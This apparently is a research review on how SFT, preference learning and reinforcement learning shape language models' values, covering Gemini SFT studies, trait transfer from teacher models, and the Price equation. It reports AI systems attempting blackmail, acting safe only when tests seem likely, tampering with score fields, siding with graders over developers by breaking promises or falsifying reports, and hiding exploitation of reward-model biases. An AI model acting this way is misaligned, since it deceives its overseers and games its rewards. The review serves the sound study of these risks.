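Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied much larger models in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026). They trained the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on only Gemini's usual SFT data, then compared the results with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

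The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- choices in ethical dilemmas, and whether the model recognised that it was in a test
- unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones that look harmful
- cheating on a programming task in which the model had to make an algorithm run faster
- behaviour on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users.

The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly across the tests. The researchers had not expected this and now see SFT as a good place to intervene on safety. They warn against applying the result to other model families and note that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. Automated graders scored the behaviour, and the researchers think many of the problems these graders flagged in the user prompts were false alarms.

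The comparison shows that pre-training and SFT are enough to produce most of the safety behaviour measured here, but reinforcement learning may still be able to change that behaviour. It would have had little measurable effect if the later stages rewarded mainly reasoning and coding, or if SFT had already produced most of what the safety rewards favoured. No version went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, so we can't tell what reinforcement learning would have done without SFT.

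### Feedback inside the supervised data

The similarity could also have arisen if the SFT data came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, since imitation could pass on what that model had learned from feedback. The behaviour would then have entered Gemini during SFT, but feedback would still be one of its sources.

A follow-up post from Google DeepMind shows that such inheritance can happen. The researchers studied traits that the SFT-only Gemini model had and some other models lacked, including a refusal to believe that the year was 2026 and a tendency to attempt blackmail in a contrived scenario. They trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, changing only which model had written the responses. Both traits persisted with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with Olmo's original responses, which DeepSeek-R1 and another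 reasoning model had written. With responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, how often the trained model showed a trait also tended to follow how often its teacher did.

Removing the obvious examples did not stop the transfer. About 7% of the prompts had a response that mentioned a date. Dropping these prompts hardly changed the model's confusion about dates, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's responses with Olmo's eliminated it. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail with the 5% of prompts that involved role-play. Apparently the model could infer the behaviour from the remaining examples when these were missing, whereas the replacement responses taught it a different behaviour.

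A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, did not follow the teacher. It depended more on the prompts, and perhaps on the base model, so a teacher's responses don't pass on all of its traits.

According to the follow-up, a behaviour is also easier to pass on once a teacher has acquired it, for example through reinforcement learning. Feedback could therefore have shaped Gemini's SFT data indirectly, through the models that wrote it. This is plausible but has not been established, because neither post states which models wrote the data or how they were trained. The indirect route is documented for DeepSeek-R1, since much of its first supervised data came from R1-Zero.

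Liu and colleagues found that opinions can pass between models even through data that contains no opinions. They had teacher models with strong political, educational or religious leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three sources, including GSM8K mathematics problems, then trained smaller student models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the student's opinions moved towards its teacher's. Some teachers had been trained with GRPO, so preferences shaped partly by feedback could reach a student that never received any.

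The same reasoning applies to *Value Drifts*. OpenAI had trained both ChatGPT and the model that wrote Alpaca's answers on human feedback. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse or stay neutral. That tendency may well have come from OpenAI's preference learning, in which case SFT on WildChat copied an earlier effect of feedback.

### Data, algorithm and starting policy

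The data have the clearest effect. With the base model and training method unchanged, WildChat and Alpaca moved Llama in different directions, and reversing the labels on the synthetic pairs made DPO move it in the opposite direction on most topics. Ordinary preference data probably had less effect largely because its pairs had less contrast. The 0.27 rise in support for climate action does not fit this explanation, since it is slightly larger than the 0.24 and 0.20 that SimPO achieved on climate with the high-contrast data, starting from the WildChat-trained Llama and Qwen models.

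The algorithm matters too. Both theory and the experiments by Liu and colleagues indicate that SFT replaces a starting opinion more readily than DPO does. The evidence that DPO does so more readily than PPO is much weaker, because the two used different learning rates and their order reversed after training on Alpaca.

The starting policy affects how much data it takes to change an opinion, and with GRPO it can determine whether the opinion changes at all. But these studies can't separate the effect of SFT from the effect of coming first. The first stage trains a base model whose positions are unsettled, while every later stage has to change positions the model already holds. Bhatia and colleagues ran preference learning only after SFT, and so did Liu and colleagues, who needed SFT to teach their base models to answer with an option number. Training a base model on the high-contrast pairs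 before any SFT, with a worked example in the prompt to supply the format, would show whether preference learning could set a model's positions as quickly as SFT does.

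## Whether feedback can give a model a new value

Most of the stances that changed during post-training were ones the base model already took some of the time. Whether feedback can give a model a value it lacked is a harder question, partly because people mean different things by a "new" value.

### What counts as new

The least demanding case is a shifted stance, where the starting model rarely took a given position and the trained model takes it most of the time. Counting answers before and after training is enough to show this, if the questions are worded in many ways and the count separates a change of opinion from a new habit of disclaiming opinions. Feedback can clearly shift a stance, since DPO took one Llama model from rarely opposing abortion to nearly always opposing it.

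A behaviour is new if the starting model practically never produced it, and showing this takes a large sample from that model. As with pass@k, a behaviour that never appears in $n$ samples could still have a true rate of up to about $3/n$, so a training run that draws $N$ samples could include up to about $3N/n$ examples of it. With 300 test samples and 100,000 training samples, that is about 1,000 examples.

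A new disposition is a tendency that also determines what a model does in situations unlike any in training. To show that a model has one, researchers have to test it in unfamiliar situations where rival explanations predict different actions. In most tests, a model that is honest only when a grader checks for honesty behaves the same as one that is always honest. Even a model that plainly pursues approval could have any of several motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that caring about reward is just one of a family of similar motivations, some of them at least as plausible.

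### The selection argument

People often argue that feedback can't create values because a model will almost never sample a response that expresses a value it lacks. On this view, which extends the sampling problem from behaviours to values, feedback can only strengthen or weaken the values a model already has.

The point about sampling is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Success on some prompts can spread to others. For example, one small model learned to switch tools on an obstacle where it had never tried switching. Also, a value is a pattern in how responses vary with the situation, and a model can often give each of the responses in that pattern without having the pattern itself.

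Take a multiple-choice question with four options, where the prompt mentions that somebody suggested option D. The influence of the suggestion is

$$h=P(\text{D}\mid\text{D suggested})-P(\text{D}\mid\text{another option suggested})$$

A model that guesses and ignores suggestions has $h=0$, but it still picks the suggested option 25% of the time. A model that always follows suggestions has $h=1$. Suppose that suggestions are right three quarters of the time and the reward depends only on the answer being right. Picking the suggested option then earns the reward 75% of the time, and picking any other particular option earns it about 8% of the time. Training can therefore take $h$ from zero to nearly one by reinforcing a response the model already gives often.

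The model does need to represent which option the prompt named, or its answers could not depend on the suggestion. So a more defensible version of the argument is that feedback builds new dispositions out of distinctions the model already represents. This limits feedback much less, because pre-training text is full of flattery, loyalty, broken promises, and students who study only for the exam, and a large model probably represents most of the distinctions that a familiar human value requires.

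### A reward for correct answers that taught deference

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) ran an experiment much like this example in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, arithmetic questions such as $(36+22)\times 6$ with four possible answers and a note that another person had suggested one of them. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different runs, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control had no suggestions. Each run had 100 updates, and each update used eight responses to each of 16 questions, for a total of 12,800 responses per run.

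To measure deference, the researchers paired each of 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions and checked how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the prompt suggested it. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. In the 10% and 25% conditions and the control, suggestions had almost no influence at the end of training.

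With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time carries no information, so the results fit what a model that is weak at arithmetic should learn. Whenever suggestions were right more often than the model's own arithmetic, following them was a good way to earn reward. Soubki and colleagues therefore understate the role of the reward when they describe the deference as a hitchhiker, a trait that spreads although the reward doesn't target it.

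Without useful suggestions in training, the influence of suggestions stayed near zero, so it was probably near zero at the start. If so, the disposition was nearly new, although the responses that made it up were common. It was also narrow. The test questions resembled the training questions, and deferring to a stranger about arithmetic is much more specific than a general wish to please.

### An equation for traits that spread

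Soubki and colleagues track such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Let $s$ score how strongly a response shows a trait, and let $T_t$ be the average score after $t$ updates. Let $\omega$ be a response's probability after the next update divided by its probability before. The average of $\omega$ is 1, so

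$$T_{t+1}-T_t=\mathbb{E}_t[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}_t[s]=\mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega,s)$$

The trait becomes more common if the responses that show it gain probability on average, whatever the reason. A second term appears when a response's score can also change, as when researchers measure the trait from the model's internal activity.

Suppose that 20% of a model's responses flatter the user, and that 60% of the flattering responses are correct, compared with 40% of the others. Overall, 44% are correct. If an update makes every correct response 1.5 times as likely, every wrong one must become about 0.61 times as likely. Flattery then rises from 20% to 22.9%, even though the update rewards only correctness. If training continued this way until every response was correct, flattery would stop at 27%, its share of the correct responses at the start. Real training can push a trait beyond that point, because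 an update that favours one flattering response may also favour others.

If no response shows the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread. Whether this proves the selection argument depends on which trait is scored. In the arithmetic experiment, the equation tracks how often the model picks a particular option, which starts well above zero. Deference is the difference between two such rates, so it can start at zero and grow. The equation's final estimates, averaged over three runs in each condition, were within 0.033 of the measured change in deference.

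The calculation needs each response's probability after the update, so it explains changes that have already happened. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that it can't forecast the rest of a run without further assumptions.

They also followed 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 steps of GRPO on school mathematics. Features initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. We can't tell from this whether training creates features, because the researchers chose only features active in at least 10% of samples and froze the layers that produced them.

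*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes other side effects of this kind. In the paper's four controlled environments, models learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests, to overclaim that their answers were correct, to copy text that raised an automatic score, or to tamper with an exposed score field. Ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved while the shortcut spread, so a rising score does not show that a model has learned only the intended skill.

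### Siding with the grader

A more worrying disposition is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that, regardless of what users or developers want. It is hard to observe because graders usually reward what developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated what graders reward from what developers want by changing what models believed about their graders.

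The team, from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented news articles, memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and a second party that prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The second party was OpenAI's leadership, the users of language models, or a fictional EU law. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

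$$\mathrm{gap}=\mathrm{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here $\mathrm{rate}_f$ is how often the model's code shows style $f$, $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the other party, and the subscripts mark which style each prefers. A gap of 1 means the model always follows the grader's preference, and a gap of −1 means it always follows the other party's.

The second party matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. When Højmark and colleagues tried documents about one party at a time, even the behavior of models trained to please a known party did not show which party it was.

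They applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on a set of longer programming exercises.

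The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and it can complete its task only by breaking the promise. This table shows how often it did so after training on each set of documents:

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
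|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the preferences multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports gave the same pattern.

This is good evidence of a disposition, because the same tendency appeared in cases involving quotation marks, loops and broken promises, and it followed beliefs the researchers had only just introduced. If later checkpoints had just absorbed the documents better, conflicts between users and leadership should have produced larger gaps too. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether longer reasoning accounted for the rise and found that it didn't.

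But the disposition seems to have been partly present before the part of the run the study covered, since the early checkpoint already favoured the grader slightly. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in almost the same share of transcripts, 30–32%, but the grader's supposed wishes had more influence on the outcome at the late checkpoint. Even the early checkpoint had been through some reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this study whether the base model had the tendency.

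Two other models provide a little more evidence. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had used reinforcement learning to make versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that cheat to gain reward. On one coding-style choice, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, so training plainly amplified an existing lean. In Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15 points, which is closer to a new disposition but a much weaker effect.

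Reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on published Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after this training and found no such rise. The study was one person's course project, and Olmo 3's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, so the result limits how far the o3 result generalises without contradicting it.

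### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Several groups have tried to explain when a disposition like this would become dominant. *Physics of RL*, a post that analyses a toy model, compares reasoning about reward with habits that score well in one environment. In this model, reasoning about reward can become dominant even when it starts very rare, if training covers enough different environments. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

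A rough calculation shows why. In a softmax policy, the push on a behaviour is proportional to how common it already is. Suppose that a local trick appears in 10% of responses in each environment, that reasoning about the grader appears in 0.1%, and that both earn the same reward. Within any one environment, the trick gets 100 times the push. But each trick works in only one environment, while pushes towards reasoning about the grader add up across all $m$ of them. The two balance when

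$$m\,p_{\text{grader}}=p_{\text{local}}$$

which here means 100 environments. If reasoning about the grader were ten times rarer, it would take 1,000. This equation is also a straight line on logarithmic scales.

The calculation assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over fully to the next. Without that transfer, the advantage disappears and there is no reason for variety to help. In the discussion under *Physics of RL*, one reader objects that arithmetic also works across many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should favour whatever transfers well, including general reasoning skills and perhaps honesty, if honesty earns as much reward.

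*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns such arguments into a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it across several models and reinforcement learning setups. It predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. This could be one reason o3 became more reward-seeking and Olmo 3 did not, though neither experiment varied the number of environments.

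In all these models, the starting policy still matters because it sets how common each strategy is at first, and so how much variety a rare strategy needs to catch up. The theory therefore supports the view that feedback amplifies dispositions the model already has, but it also makes that view much less reassuring, since a disposition could start out too rare for any ordinary test to detect.

### Rewarding good traits directly

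The same breadth could also help developers. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), OpenAI trained a model on a broad set of tasks and included a small amount of training that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model did better on most of more than 50 evaluations than one trained with the same amount of computing but without the trait training. The evaluations included tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful advice. The improvements extended to domains and graders that training hadn't used, even when all the trait training came from a single domain.

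That meets the main test for a disposition, but the disposition probably isn't new, because a current OpenAI model is already truthful and open to correction much of the time. Feedback seems to have made existing good traits stronger and more consistent.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce the result with open models. On GPT-OSS-20B, 100 steps of GRPO, each with 512 responses, improved the traits in domains left out of training, raised scores on general alignment tests, and made the model more robust to prompts that assign it a harmful persona. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for these models, or that newer models had less room to improve. If the second explanation is right, a weak starting trait helped here, although a weak start hurts when a model can't find the right answer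 to a hard problem.

The most striking case involving a behaviour that the starting model seemed to lack is a small experiment in which the model set its own reward. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the software prompted the model for a reward from 0 to 9 and used that number in training. The model therefore influenced which responses could be reinforced and also controlled the reward for each one.

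Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the prompts in the same order, and every run produced a somewhat different model. One expressed loyalty to the party, one expressed love for the universe, and another praised its own answers as worth full marks. The starting model had always identified itself as Qwen3.5 and denied having feelings, but many of the trained versions claimed to have feelings or be conscious.

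Those claims are weaker evidence of a new behaviour than they seem. Zhong points out that many of the trained models answered yes to almost any question, although some claimed feelings without this bias. Each run also drew 38,400 responses. To show that a run was likely to average less than one such claim by chance, Zhong would have needed to find none in more than 115,000 samples from the untrained model. The variety of outcomes suggests that the starting model had many rare ways of talking about itself, and that early luck decided which became common. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar pattern as "rich-get-richer dynamics".

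### Documents and demonstrations

Developers can also try to give a model values before feedback begins. Geodesic, a research group, focuses on what a model has learned from pre-training, later training on selected text, and supervised examples by the time heavy reinforcement learning starts. These methods don't require the model to sample anything, because the developer supplies the text.

Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models they had trained with supervised examples. They instructed gpt-oss-120b to act on behalf of the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and kept the runs in which its final action matched that party's wishes. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as though pleasing that party were its own goal, and fine-tuned a separate model on the results for each party. On short Python tasks, each model favoured the party it had learned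 to please. On one style choice, the grader's model favoured the grader over the user by 81 points.

The original model could already adopt this disposition when asked, and demonstrations made it the default. But they didn't fully override what the model had learned before. On three of four evaluations, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than the original gpt-oss-120b had. This leaning shrank during development as the training data became more varied, so more examples might have eliminated it.

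Demonstrations can also carry values that nobody chose. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists seven hypotheses for why this happens. One is that each example serves in training as evidence about what sort of assistant would have written it. A model might then acquire a whole character from examples that show only parts of it, which would explain why removing the obvious examples of a trait often fails to remove the trait.

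If that is right, documents that describe a character should work too. Because of this possibility, Højmark and colleagues kept AI models out of their documents and described only what each party rewards or prefers. If the documents had shown models adopting a style, the trained model might have copied them.

Documents can also supply the beliefs a model uses when it acts on a disposition. According to Højmark and colleagues, Marks and colleagues (2025) showed that models trained on documents about reward models' preferences then act in line with those preferences. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replication of a model with such an objective, for testing methods of finding hidden objectives. The model exploits reward models' biases and hides that it does so. Because developers deliberately trained the goal into these models, the results show that training can install a goal,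 but not that feedback alone would have produced it.

These experiments put different values into different models, so we can't use them to rank documents, demonstrations and feedback. But the o3 checkpoints show how feedback can change the effect of documents. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise far less often, even the set that described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient. At the late checkpoint, only the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty lowered the rate of broken promises. The documents about honest-minded leaders and a grader that rewarded finished tasks left it near its original level.
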